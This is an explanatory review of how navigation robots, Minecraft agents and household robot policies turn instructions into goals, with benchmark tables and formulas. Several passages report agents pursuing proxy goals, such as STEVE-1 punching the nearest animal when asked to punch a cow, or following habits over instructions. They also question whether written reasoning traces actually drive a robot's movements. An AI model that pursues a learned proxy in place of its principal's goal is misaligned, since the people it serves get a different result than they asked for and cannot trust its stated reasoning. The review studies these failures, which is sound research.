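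In object-goal navigation, a simulated robot starts in a building it has never seen and receives the name of an object, such as "towel". At each step it can move 0.25 m forward, turn 30°, look up or down, or stop. It usually counts as successful if, in at most 500 steps, it chooses to stop within 1 m of any towel. The agent that relied on wall colour did a version of this task. Early benchmarks used 6 to 21 types of object, while open-vocabulary benchmarks allow a much wider range of names. Most tests run in Habitat, a simulator that loads 3D scans of real buildings from collections such as HM3D and MP3D.

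### Scoring a search

Success rate is the share of searches that succeed. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended a second measure, SPL (success weighted by path length), which also rewards short routes:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ S_i × l_i / max(p_i, l_i)

Here N is the number of searches, S_i is 1 if search i succeeds and 0 if it fails, l_i is the length of the shortest path to the target, and p_i is the length of the robot's path. Suppose the nearest towel is 6 m away, but the robot tries the kitchen first and walks 15 m before stopping beside the towel. That search scores 6/15 = 0.4. If the robot had walked past the towel and stopped in a bedroom, it would have scored 0.

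According to the 2018 recommendation, an SPL of 0.5 was a good score in complex new buildings. SPL is harsh on searches, because a robot that doesn't know where the towel is can't be expected to take the shortest path. It also ignores time wasted pausing or turning on the spot, as *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out.

### CLIP on Wheels

Gadre, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *CoWs on Pasture*, introduced CLIP on Wheels, which needs no navigation training. The robot maps the floor using a depth camera, which measures the distance to surfaces. It explores by heading for the nearest frontier, a boundary between open floor and unmapped space.

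Meanwhile, a localizer scores how well each part of the image matches the target's name. One version cuts the image into nine patches and compares CLIP's code for each patch with its code for the name. The software adds the scores to the map. When a location's score passes a threshold, the robot goes there and stops.

Another version traces which pixels raise CLIP's score for the target's name. Such methods normally rescale the pixel scores so that the strongest pixel always gets a 1, which would produce a match in every room. Gadre and colleagues removed the rescaling, and the scores then stayed low when the target wasn't in view.

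### ZSON

Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *ZSON*, trained a navigation policy without labelling any objects. Relying on CLIP's matching codes for pictures and words, they trained the policy π with a picture as the goal and later replaced it with words:

training: action = π(camera image, CLIP code of a photograph)
testing: action = π(camera image, CLIP code of the word "sink")

In training, the agent earned reward for approaching the spot where the photograph was taken, stopping within 1 m of it and facing the same way as the camera. Software can generate such goals, so the researchers could train the agent in 800 scanned buildings without labels.

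Two changes helped the agent more with finding named objects than with its training task, reaching the location shown in a photograph. Pretraining the network that processes camera images raised success by 4.5 to 5.8 points with photographs and by 9.4 to 10.4 points with named objects. Training in 800 buildings instead of 72 slightly lowered success with photographs but raised it by 6.6 points with named objects.

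Majumdar and colleagues also ran the agent five times in one house with each of several longer instructions. It looked for a "kitchen sink" in the kitchen and a "bathroom sink" in the bathroom, and it went to the kitchen when asked for "a sink and a stove". These runs don't show whether it was searching for the objects or for the room that usually contains them. A stove in a bedroom would distinguish the two goals, and they acknowledge that their agents may struggle in such a scene.

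### VLFM

Vision-Language Frontier Maps, or VLFM, uses image-text similarity to decide where to explore, whereas CLIP on Wheels uses it only to detect the target. Yokoyama, Ha and colleagues (2023), in *VLFM*, describe a search as follows:

1. The robot turns in a full circle. Software maps the open floor from the depth images and marks the midpoint of each frontier.
2. BLIP-2, an image-text model, compares the current image with a sentence such as "Seems like there is a towel ahead" and returns one similarity score.
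3. The software assigns that score to all the floor in view, except areas behind obstacles. This makes a second map, the value map.
4. If part of the floor already has a score, the software averages the old and new scores, giving more weight to the one from the more central view.
5. The robot heads for the frontier with the highest value and updates both maps as it moves.
6. A separate object detector checks the images for the target. Once it reports one, the robot goes to the nearest point on that object and stops. If no frontiers remain, the robot stops and the search fails.

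The weight in step 4 is a confidence c, which depends on the angle θ between the spot and the centre of the camera's view, whose full width is θ_fov:

c = cos²( θ / (θ_fov / 2) × π/2 )

It is 1 at the centre of the image and 0 at the left and right edges. The new value v and confidence are

v_new = (c_now × v_now + c_old × v_old) / (c_now + c_old)
c_new = (c_now² + c_old²) / (c_now + c_old)

The formula printed in the paper omits v_now, but the paper's text describes the average given here. Suppose the camera's view is 80° wide and a doorway first appears 20° from the centre, in an image that scores 0.20. The doorway's confidence is cos²(45°) = 0.5. The robot then turns to face the doorway, which gives a confidence of 1, and the new image scores 0.35. The doorway's value becomes (0.35 + 0.5 × 0.20) / 1.5 = 0.30, and its confidence becomes 1.25 / 1.5 = 0.83.

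Averaging the scores improved success more than weighting the average did. On HM3D, success was 44.5% when each new score replaced the old one, 51.8% with a plain average and 52.5% with a weighted average.

The table gives success rates and SPL in percent on the early benchmarks, which use only common types of object.

| System | Navigation training | HM3D, 6 types | MP3D, 21 types |
|---|---|---|---|
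| CLIP on Wheels | None | – | 7.4 / 3.7 |
| ZSON | Photographs as goals | 25.5 / 12.6 | 15.3 / 4.8 |
| VLFM | Reaching a given point, without naming objects | 52.5 / 30.4 | 36.4 / 17.5 |
| PIRLNav | 77,000 human demonstrations of finding objects | 64.1 / 27.1 | – |

The table's figures for CLIP on Wheels are from the VLFM paper. The ZSON paper reports 11.1% success and an SPL of 6.3 for the same method. ZSON had only a colour camera, while CLIP on Wheels and VLFM also used depth, so the table doesn't compare the search methods alone.

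### Names absent from training

*HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) is the main open-vocabulary benchmark, with 379 types of object in 181 scanned buildings. All test buildings are new to the agent. The targets fall into three groups: types that were goals in training, close synonyms of those (such as "sofa" for "couch"), and types unlike any training goal. The researchers sorted the new names by how similar their language-model embeddings were to those of the training names.

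The paper's best policy without a separate detector, DAgRL, used frozen SigLIP encoders to process images and target names. It learned to search by imitating an automatic explorer and then by reinforcement learning. The table compares its success rates (%) with those of VLFM and of a version of DAgRL that switches to an object detector once the target appears.

| System | Seen types | Synonyms | Unseen types |
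|---|---|---|---|
| DAgRL | 41.3 | 29.4 | 18.3 |
| DAgRL with detector | 38.5 | 39.0 | 37.1 |
| VLFM | 35.2 | 32.4 | 35.2 |

DAgRL succeeded less than half as often on unseen object types as on seen ones, although its encoders had learned from web images and text. Navigation training had apparently taught it to use the encoders' outputs to find the training goals but not others. The detector nearly eliminated this drop. However, "unseen" only means absent from navigation training, and the detector had learned from many more object types, possibly including some of those in the test.

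### The best systems of 2025 and 2026

Most recent systems fine-tune a vision-language model to choose the robot's movements. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) reports 53.1% for its own model on the unseen types, just below the 54.0% of *ABot-N0* (2026), which trained on 1.8 million object-search trajectories. *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reached 53.9% with two models. One writes down the objects in view and the distance to the target, and the other reads this text along with the images and chooses the movement.

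Systems without navigation training for object search are not far behind those with it. *DRIVE-Nav* (2026) reports a 50.2% success rate and an SPL of 32.6% on HM3D-OVON. *SAP-Nav* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check a candidate object before the robot stops, and reports the highest success rate on unseen object types of the methods it compares.

Liu and colleagues also found that the benchmark counts many correct stops as failures. If the goal is "couch", for example, a robot fails if it stops at a couch labelled "sofa". Other objects have no label or the wrong one. The researchers merged 2,408 labels into 540 types and removed the 23% of unseen-type searches with annotation errors. Their automatic explorer, which uses the simulator's own labels, then succeeded in 96% of searches, up from 72%.

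| System | Seen types | Unseen types | Unseen types, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | 40.0 | 39.0 | 52.8 |
| Uni-NaVid (2025) | 35.4 | 32.1 | 41.0 |
| LightNav-0 (2026) | 52.0 | 47.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen-RobotNav (2026) | 57.7 | 53.1 | – |
| ABot-N0 (2026) | – | 54.0 | – |
| StopWatch (2026) | 60.4 | 53.9 | 69.6 |

StopWatch reports its own runs of four of these systems, and the scores for Qwen-RobotNav and ABot-N0 come from the Qwen report. VLFM scored 3.8 points higher on unseen types here than in the HM3D-OVON paper, so the gaps of less than a point between the three leaders mean little. VLFM also beat Uni-NaVid, which was trained for navigation, on every benchmark with corrected scoring.

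Scores are much higher for the six common object types in HM3D, where *VLingNav* (2026) reports about 79% success, compared with 73.7% for Uni-NaVid. *EffiNav* (2026) notes that many HM3D-OVON targets lie within 4 m of the starting point, while most HM3D targets are 3 to 6 m away, so distance doesn't explain why unseen names are harder.

### Failures to recognize the target

A robot can stop at the wrong object because the image-text model reports a target that isn't there, or walk past the right one because the model misses it. Raising the detection threshold reduces the first error but increases the second. When Liu and colleagues replaced their perception model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, it detected the target in 89.7% of the images that showed it, up from 77.9%. But it also reported more objects that weren't in the labels, and success fell from 78.6% to 72.9%. GPT-6 Astra detected the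 target 95.9% of the time and raised success to 81.4%, but each step took at least nine seconds instead of one. In all these tests, the policy received the true distance to the target.

Stopping at the right moment is a separate problem. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, a 2026 review, recommends comparing the success rate with the oracle success rate, which counts a search as successful if the agent was ever close enough to the target. A large gap means the agent has trouble knowing when to stop. In a test with new types of objects, a single fine-tuned policy came within 0.25 m of the target in 76% of searches but succeeded in only 52%. When the researchers supplied correct text about the objects in view and the distance to the target, success rose to 89%.

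In one search for a flower vase, LightNav-0 had the vase in view at step 40, turned away, and eventually stopped 7.4 m from it. Such failures probably reflect a limited ability to recognize the target, although this one looks like pursuit of another goal. Correct information about the target fixed most of them in the single policy.

The policy can also stop too early. In the two-model system, underestimating the distance to a visible target caused 26% of failures, and misjudging whether the target was in view caused another 43%. The model missed small or thin objects, such as hangers and bottles, most often.

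### Ignored descriptions

To find "a red apple" when there is also a green one, an agent must tell them apart by color. Gadre and colleagues built a benchmark called PASTURE to test agents on such descriptions, with 360 searches for each kind of description. The table gives success rates for a version of CLIP on Wheels that uses OWL-ViT, a detector built from a CLIP-like model.

| Target | Example | Success |
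|---|---|---|
| Common object, from an earlier benchmark | Apple | 26.7% |
| Uncommon object | Tie-dye surfboard | 32.8% |
| Described by appearance | Small, red apple | 26.4% |
| The same, with a similar object in the room | Red apple beside a green one | 19.4% |
| Described by position | House plant on a dresser near a spray bottle | 19.4% |
| The same, with a similar object in the room | – | 16.1% |
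| Hidden object | Mug under the bed | 19.2% |

The system found uncommon objects more often than common ones, probably because uncommon objects still appear in web images. Descriptions didn't help, and describing an object's position worked worse than describing its appearance. When a similar object was in the room, a larger share of failures came from the localizer. These errors come from the image-text model, since adding another apple doesn't make the room harder to explore. Zhou, Yap and colleagues (2026) also note in *Memory Over Maps* that models like CLIP struggle with fine attributes and spatial relations.

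A version of CLIP on Wheels that located objects by using CLIP to choose between phrases such as "a plant in the top left of the image" did even worse, succeeding in at most 2.5% of PASTURE searches. Splitting the image into patches and scoring each one raised this to 14.2%.

### Failures of exploration

A robot can fail to find an object because it never looks in the right place. In Gadre and colleagues' analysis, such failures were about as common as failures of the localizer. Better use of the image-text model doesn't always prevent them. VLFM, for example, can't change floors, and that alone made it fail 14.6% of searches in HM3D and 9.6% in MP3D.

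Errors in the map also hurt exploration. When Yokoyama and colleagues added realistic noise to the robot's movements and position readings, VLFM's success rate on unseen object types fell from 35.2% to 29.1%. DAgRL with a detector fell only from 37.1% to 36.9%, because its search policy uses colour images and doesn't build a map.

The same researchers sorted DAgRL's failures by type of target. Failures where the robot never saw the target stayed between 16.8% and 20.5% across the three groups. But failures where it saw the target and ignored it until time ran out rose from 2.6% for seen types to 16.8% for unseen ones, and those where it reached the target, left and stopped elsewhere rose from 2.2% to 17.8%. Exploration therefore transferred to unseen types much better than recognition did.

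Zhou and colleagues gave their system images of the building in advance, so the robot didn't have to explore. Even so, it succeeded in only 76.7% of HM3D trials.

### Errors that researchers can inspect

CLIP on Wheels and VLFM represent the goal with an explicit score for how closely an image matches text naming the target. Researchers can look up which image gave a frontier (an edge of the explored area) its high value, or which object the detector mistook for a towel. The rule that sends the robot to the best match is written by hand, so training on movements can't tie it to a wall colour. The image-text model can still favour a misleading cue, such as bathroom tiles when the target is a towel, and researchers can't tell from the score alone why it is high.

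ZSON and DAgRL also receive the goal as a code from an image-text model, but they use a trained network to turn it into actions. If such an agent goes to the wrong room, its path doesn't show whether it misunderstood the name or learned to look for something else. Telling these apart requires a test such as the stove in the bedroom.

The text in StopWatch makes a learned policy easier to inspect, because researchers can correct one part of the text and measure the effect. In the searches for unseen object types used to test corrections, the system succeeded 69.6% of the time with its predicted text. Correcting the distance whenever the model had rightly reported the target raised this to 78.6%, and also correcting the list of objects raised it to 91.6%. But writing out text doesn't by itself make a policy more successful. A single model that wrote the text and then chose the movement succeeded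 in 50.7% of searches, compared with 63.6% for a policy that used no text.

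## Minecraft agents trained on internet video and text

CLIP on Wheels and VLFM use web data only for recognition and leave movement to ordinary software. Some Minecraft agents also learn how to move from web data. Minecraft places a player in a randomly generated world of blocks, where the player can gather materials, craft tools, build, hunt or wander. It is useful for studying goals because the game sets no single objective and players have posted a lot of footage online. The game also keeps a count of what each player is carrying, so a program can detect when an agent told to get dirt collects wood instead.

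The agents below mostly use the same mouse and keyboard controls as people, which makes the game hard to learn by trial and error. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that they have to move and fight in a 3D world and operate menus to craft items. Even an agent already facing a tree has to hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row to get one log. If it pressed or released the button at random at each step, its chance of success would be 1 in 2⁶⁰.

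### Learning to play from unlabelled video

A video shows what a player saw but not which keys the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, worked out the missing keys with an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers the action at each moment of a video. At OpenAI, they hired people to play, recorded their keypresses and mouse movements, and trained the model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. They then trained a policy to imitate the actions it inferred. The two networks predict the same action a_t from different frames o:

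inverse-dynamics model: a_t from o_1, …, o_T (the whole clip)
policy: a_t from o_1, …, o_t (the frames so far)

The inverse-dynamics model has an easier task than the policy because it can use later frames to identify an action. If the inventory screen opens in the next frame, for example, the player has just pressed the inventory key. The policy has to predict the player's next action without seeing later frames. On recordings kept out of training, the inverse-dynamics model identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly.

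Researchers found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and kept about 70,000 after removing other game modes and footage with logos or the player's face on screen. They used this footage to train a policy with half a billion parameters. Without any instruction or further training, it chopped down trees, turned logs into planks, hunted animals, fought zombies, swam and took items from village chests. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for players the researchers hired. After fine-tuning on footage of the early game, it got as far as making stone tools. With reinforcement learning, it then learned to make diamond tools, which take a skilled person more than 20 minutes.

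Unlike a robot VLA, whose web data contains no robot movements, VPT learned its skills from the web, along with the habits of the people who posted the videos. Its training specified no goal, so the policy tends to do what players usually did in each situation. Baker and colleagues also tried giving it text instructions, but it often ignored them and followed the players' habits.

### A video code as the goal

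*MineDojo* (2022) introduced MineCLIP, a version of CLIP for Minecraft. MineCLIP learned from YouTube videos and their transcripts to give a short clip and a matching sentence similar embeddings. *MineDojo* then used the similarity between an agent's gameplay and its instruction as a reward for reinforcement learning.

Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, used the code itself as the goal. They fine-tuned VPT to take a MineCLIP video code as an extra input, using about a month of gameplay without written instructions. Their method, called hindsight relabelling, treats whatever a player ended up doing as what the player was trying to do:

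1. Pick a random moment in a recording, 15 to 200 steps after the last one picked.
2. Compute MineCLIP's code for the 16 frames ending at that moment.
3. Use that code as the goal for all the steps since the last picked moment, and train the policy to predict the player's actions from the frames and the goal.

If a player walks to a tree and has broken off a log by step 150, the code that represents the log breaking becomes the goal for the whole walk, and the policy learns which actions lead to that outcome.

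At test time, the goal usually starts as text. ZSON could directly replace a photograph's code with a word's code, but Lifshitz and colleagues found that it worked better to add a small network, called the prior, that turns the text code into a likely video code. They trained the prior on 2,000 clips that people had labelled, less than half an hour of footage, and 50,000 pairs of text and video that MineCLIP matched automatically. The fine-tuning cost about $60 of computing.

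### Where STEVE-1 follows the instruction

The researchers gave STEVE-1 two and a half minutes per attempt and counted the items it collected. With the relevant instruction, it collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT did without an instruction. It also collected 3.3 times as much dirt and 4.4 times as much wood as the version of VPT that Baker and colleagues trained with text, although that version had twice as long to play.

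A better test of whether the instruction sets the goal is to count the same item under different instructions:

| Instruction | Average dirt collected |
|---|---|
| Break a flower | 0.7 |
| Collect seeds | 2.7 |
| Dig as far as possible | 3.9 |
| Get dirt | 9.2 |
| Get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt | 26.7 |

The amount of dirt STEVE-1 collects changes with the instruction, so it isn't simply digging out of habit. When an instruction was unrelated to an item, STEVE-1 usually collected less of that item than VPT did without instructions. But the instructions in the last two rows mean the same thing, and STEVE-1 collected nearly three times as much dirt with the longer one. The instruction seems to change how strongly the policy favours digging, rather than set a goal that the policy either has or lacks.

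To test how STEVE-1 handles unfamiliar instructions, the researchers removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" from the prior's training data and retrained the prior. STEVE-1 could still dig holes and collect dirt on request, though it performed slightly worse across all tasks. However, MineCLIP's web videos had included those words, and the policy's training data had included players digging. The result shows that the prior can handle words missing from its own training data, but not that the policy can pursue a new kind of goal.

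### Where it falls back on habit

STEVE-1 needed strong guidance, the method that Fang and colleagues used to amplify the effect of a robot VLA's instruction. At the best guidance strength for each item, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds as it did without guidance. It travelled only 1.7 times as far, probably because VPT already tends to run around. Performance on dirt and wood peaked at a guidance strength λ between 5 and 7 and declined at higher values.

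Hindsight relabelling may explain why the goal has so little influence. If the recent frames show a player with an axe walking towards a tree, the policy can predict the next action without the goal. Xu and colleagues made the same point about robot demonstrations, where the arm's movement soon reveals the target.

The researchers also reviewed recordings of STEVE-1 pursuing 11 goals given as video clips. For eight of the goals, it did the requested activity more often than any other. When asked to break leaves, it broke wood more often. When asked to swim, it explored more often, and when asked to go underwater, it swam more often. The last two are weak evidence of a wrong goal, because an agent can explore while it swims and has to swim to get underwater. Breaking wood instead of leaves looks more like a habit, since players need wood to make almost everything.

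Lifshitz and colleagues connect one of STEVE-1's common mistakes to goal misgeneralization. When the goal was a video of someone punching a cow, STEVE-1 might run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch that. It can punch cows, at least when it is close to one and looking at it, so lack of skill doesn't explain the mistake. In the training footage, players who punched a cow had always just gone to that cow, which was probably often the nearest animal. If so, "punch a cow" and "punch the nearest animal" would usually predict the same actions.

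The researchers think this tendency comes from MineCLIP's codes and can be useful. If there are no cows nearby, punching a sheep may be the closest thing the agent can do to punching a cow, but it is a mistake when a cow is also in reach. They noticed fewer such mistakes after training on more data, but they didn't measure the trend. An experiment like the robot tests with target replacement would put a cow and a sheep at different distances and count how often the agent punches each one.

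STEVE-1 could also follow a goal too literally. If the clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. This fits its training, in which the clip stood for the outcome to reach, here an intact block. For the prior's automatically matched clips, the researchers moved the selection a few frames later so that the clips were more likely to show the block breaking.

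The agent mostly failed at tasks with several stages. Success was close to zero when the researchers asked directly for a tower or wooden planks, but rose to 50% for the tower and 70% for the planks when they asked for the materials first. The goals in training were at most 200 steps ahead, about ten seconds of play, so the agent had not practised longer tasks.

Pretraining on web video mainly helped STEVE-1 with skills. A version trained from random weights could collect dirt fairly well but couldn't find and chop down trees.

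### Goals given as a demonstration

A clip of an outcome leaves out how to reach it. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GROOT*, trained an agent, unrelated to Nvidia's GR00T robot models, that watches a longer video of the task and then does the same thing in another part of the world. One network compresses the video into a goal code g, and a policy tries to reproduce the player's actions from that code and the frames so far. Training reduces

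loss = −Σ log π(a_t | frames so far, g) + β × KL(g from the whole clip ‖ g guessed from the frames so far)

The KL term, weighted by β, measures how different two probability distributions are. It penalizes the code for containing details that earlier frames don't suggest, such as the exact terrain in the video. Adding this term doubled the amount of seagrass the agent collected and increased the wood it collected by half, but made little difference to its use of a bow.

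Cai and colleagues built a set of 30 tasks and asked ten players to compare pairs of recordings from different agents. GROOT was rated 150 points above the best earlier agent, which means it would win about 70% of comparisons against it, but it was still far below the human players. STEVE-1 with video goals was better than GROOT at crafting.

To get the agents to find diamonds, the researchers showed them one video of digging down and another of mining horizontally. GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts and STEVE-1 in none. Such a small difference could be chance, but the recordings support it, showing that GROOT stayed at the right depth while STEVE-1 soon sank to the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world. STEVE-1's goal showed what mining looks like but apparently didn't make it stay at one depth.

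GROOT built snow golems in 60% of attempts and obsidian in 50%. It often failed to select the right item because it couldn't recognize which one it was carrying, which is a capability failure. Its behaviour also depended heavily on which reference video the researchers chose, and they suspect that the code it learned for a video doesn't always match the goal a person means by it. The codes for chopping trees and harvesting crops partly overlapped, probably because both tasks consist mostly of repeated attacks. A video of someone chopping one kind of tree also doesn't show whether the type of tree matters.

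### General image encoders in video games

VPT learned to interpret images from Minecraft footage. Using encoders trained on photographs might take fewer resources, but game graphics look quite different from photographs. In *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games*, Schäfer, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared ten frozen pretrained encoders with encoders trained from scratch alongside the policy. They tested the encoders in Minecraft, the shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive (CS:GO) and Minecraft Dungeons, an action game seen from above. The Minecraft policies learned from 40 minutes of human play and then had one minute to chop down a tree. The table gives averages over three training runs.

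| Encoder | Minecraft, all data | Minecraft, 10% of data | CS:GO, kills per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 32.0% | 15.0% | 5.5 |
| DINOv2, medium | 25.3% | 17.0% | 3.0 |
| CLIP, medium transformer | 11.3% | – | 6.0 |
| Transformer from scratch, larger images | 24.3% | 10.3% | 0.2 |
| Small transformer from scratch | 23.3% | 16.5% | 0.1 |
| ResNet from scratch, with altered images | 10.0% | – | 17.4 |

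DINOv2 worked best in Minecraft and Minecraft Dungeons, but in CS:GO every pretrained encoder did much worse than the best networks trained from scratch. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the CS:GO shooting range has too little contrast between enemies and background for encoders trained on photographs. With only a tenth of the Minecraft demonstrations, success fell by about a third to a half for policies with pretrained encoders and by a similar amount for those trained from scratch.

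A VPT policy with 248 million parameters reached 55% on the same tree task, though it had trained on far more gameplay. Like the robot studies that trained one policy per task, these results measure how well each encoder supports a skill, but not which goal the policy learned.

### Starting from a vision-language model

In *JARVIS-VLA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to write mouse and keyboard actions as tokens, as RT-2 does for robot movements. They first trained it on about 277,000 text entries about Minecraft, then on captions, questions and about 404,000 examples of locating objects in game images. They then trained it to imitate gameplay, with its vision encoder frozen.

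The researchers scored it on four groups of at least five tasks each, with at least 30 attempts per task. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Agent | Mining blocks | Killing animals and monsters | Crafting | Smelting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, fine-tuned by imitation | 33 | 44 | 41 | 5 |
| STEVE-1 | 54 | 38 | 57 | 33 |
| GROOT | 67 | 52 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned directly on the tasks | 79 | 84 | 60 | 7 |
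| Qwen2-VL, more gameplay first | 75 | 86 | 65 | 29 |
| JARVIS-VLA | 88 | 95 | 77 | 70 |

The comparison with the older agents is uneven because Li and colleagues collected more than 100 demonstrations of each test task to fine-tune the Qwen2-VL agents. The last three rows are a fairer comparison because all three agents were fine-tuned this way. Training on text and images about Minecraft helped more than training on extra gameplay, especially in smelting, even though JARVIS-VLA used 21% as much gameplay as the version trained on more of it. In a separate test of the three kinds of extra material, training to locate objects helped most.

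These scores come from tasks with over 100 demonstrations each, not from unseen instructions, so an agent could learn "cook the beef" as a label for a practised routine, as policies can with LIBERO's instructions. The researchers also ran JARVIS-VLA on about 1,000 instructions and posted videos, which show the range of things it can do but not how reliably it does them.

An earlier system, ROCKET-1, instead uses visual prompts to give the agent its target. According to *GROW* (2026), these prompts pass a vision-language model's decisions to a separate low-level policy and tie them to places in the scene. In principle, pointing to a particular cow avoids the confusion that sent STEVE-1 to the nearest animal. Marking an object with a coloured pixel avoided similar confusion for the robot policy MOO. *GROW* also reports that ROCKET-3 uses reinforcement learning to explore unfamiliar surroundings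 better.

*3A-VLA* (2026) comes closer to testing agents on unfamiliar tasks. It compares its agent with an earlier one, OpenHA, and describes the results as out-of-distribution, meaning outside what the agents trained on. The table gives success rates in percent for a small set of tasks and the full set.

| Tasks | OpenHA, small / full | 3A-VLA, small / full |
|---|---|---|
| Combat | 40.0 / 31.9 | 45.9 / 35.4 |
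| Other tasks in the 3D world | 37.0 / 30.1 | 40.6 / 33.5 |
| Menus | 33.3 / 32.5 | 34.7 / 34.8 |

Both agents fail about two thirds of the tasks in the full set. These tasks differ from those in the JARVIS-VLA tests, so the lower scores don't measure how much unfamiliarity reduces performance. 3A-VLA also finished combat tasks faster, in an average of 271 steps instead of 316. But success rates and speed don't show whether an agent that failed attacked the wrong creature or lost to the right one.

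## Robot policies that plan or reason before acting in unfamiliar homes

Household robots have trouble with tasks that take several stages, as the Minecraft agent STEVE-1 does. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that can put a plate in the sink may fail to choose a first step when asked to clean the kitchen.

Many robot systems therefore work on two levels. A planner, usually a vision-language model, takes the request and the current camera image and writes the next short step, such as "put the plate in the sink". A low-level policy carries out that step, and the planner then looks at a new image and writes the next one. A step turns out as the person wanted only if both levels do their part:

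P(right result) = P(planner picks the right step) × P(policy attempts that step) × P(movement succeeds)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier parts going well. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95, the result is right 51% of the time. A perfect planner would raise that only to 57%, because the policy would still attempt something else in four steps out of ten. Policies that choose their target based on the scene fail at this middle stage.

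### Choosing from a list of skills

Google researchers built an early planner of this kind, SayCan, in 2022. Ahn, Brohan and others described it in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. Their robot had a fixed list of practised skills, each with a short description. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a separately trained network estimated from the camera image how likely the robot was to succeed at it. The robot then used the skill with the highest product:

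score = P(skill is useful, given the request and the steps so far) × P(skill succeeds, given the camera image)

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The language model might give 0.5 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "find a sponge". If the chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9, multiplying gives scores of 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

The language model in SayCan received no images of the kitchen and could only choose from a fixed list of skills. Later planners use camera images and write their own steps, so they can name objects that nobody listed in advance. But they can also write steps that the low-level policy never learned to follow.

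### π0.5 in new homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a policy that uses one model both to choose the steps and to move the robot. Hi Robot, an earlier system from the same company, used a separate model for each. When someone asks π0.5 to clean the bedroom, it first writes a step such as "pick up the pillow". Its action expert then generates one second of movement from that instruction by flow matching.

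Choosing steps requires its own training data. Some of the examples pair a picture, such as an unmade bed, with the right next step. In others, a person coaches the robot through a chore by telling it what to do at each stage. The company mixed these with several other sources:

- web data, consisting of image captions, questions about images and object locations
- recordings from stationary robot arms placed in many homes
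- recordings from the various robots in π0's training set
- about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots doing household chores

In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than wheeled robots doing household chores.

The researchers then put wheeled robots in homes that were not in the training data and asked them to put away dishes, make a bed or clean up a bedroom floor. They also compared the full model with versions that lacked one data source. One test used whole cleaning tasks, and the other asked the robot to put particular objects into a drawer, including kinds of object not in the training data. In each test, they measured how often the robot's behaviour matched the instruction and how often it completed the steps. The table gives both as percentages, with instruction following first.

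| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Unfamiliar objects into a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 / 83 | 94 / 94 |
| Without web data | 86 / 82 | 80 / 74 |
| Without π0's data from various robots | 74 / 67 | 67 / 49 |
| Without stationary arms in many homes | 66 / 57 | 33 / 31 |

Web data made almost no difference to the cleaning tasks but helped the robot identify unfamiliar objects. Recordings from other robots mattered more in both tests. Without the recordings from stationary arms, the robot followed only a third of the instructions about unfamiliar objects, even though its model was still pretrained on web data. So the robot needed training on handling objects in many homes as well as knowledge of what objects are called.

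The two measures also help to distinguish failures to follow an instruction from failures to complete it. Without the stationary arms' data, the robot followed 33% of the instructions and completed 31%, so it nearly always succeeded when it attempted the right task. Without π0's data, it completed about 73% of the instructions it followed, so it also lacked some skill. But a low following rate doesn't show that the robot pursued another goal, because a robot that moves its arm aimlessly isn't following the instruction either.

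The number of homes in the training data mattered too. Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 on different numbers of environments and compared them with a model that had also trained in the test home. With about 100 environments, π0.5 performed almost as well as that model. The company says π0.5 still makes mistakes in choosing steps and in moving.

### Writing out the reasoning

Some policies write more than the next step. In embodied chain-of-thought, a method that Zawalski and others introduced in 2024, the policy writes its reasoning about the task and the scene before it outputs a movement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) applies this idea at both levels. Its planner is a vision-language model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and its low-level policy is a VLA called Gemini Robotics 1.5. The report gives packing a suitcase for a trip to London as an example:

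1. With the user's permission, the planner looks up the travel itinerary and the weather forecast and works out which clothes to pack.
2. It writes a plan and sends the VLA one instruction at a time, such as packing the rain jacket.
3. The VLA divides that instruction into parts that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe.
4. It carries out each part directly, or first writes it as simple motions, such as moving the gripper to the left or closing it.
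5. The planner checks whether the instruction has succeeded and decides when to send the next one.

In this example, the planner supplies information that the request "pack the suitcase" leaves out. The request doesn't mention rain, and no robot demonstration could have shown next week's weather.

The researchers tested the VLA's own reasoning on tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour, by running the same model on the same robots with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning led to what they call a sizable improvement in progress, a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks. They think it helps because the model can first use its language and vision skills to turn "sort the clothes" into "move the gripper to the left, closer to the clothes", and then only has to turn that simpler instruction into movement.

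The researchers also argue that written reasoning lets people inspect what the robot is about to do. In one trace, the model writes that it will put a tennis ball in a bag, then turns to a water bottle once the ball is in. But a trace is informative only if the robot's movement depends on it. Lin and colleagues' small VLA often followed a misleading image instead of its written movement instruction. Researchers could test this dependence directly by replacing a written thought with a different one and checking whether the arm moves differently.

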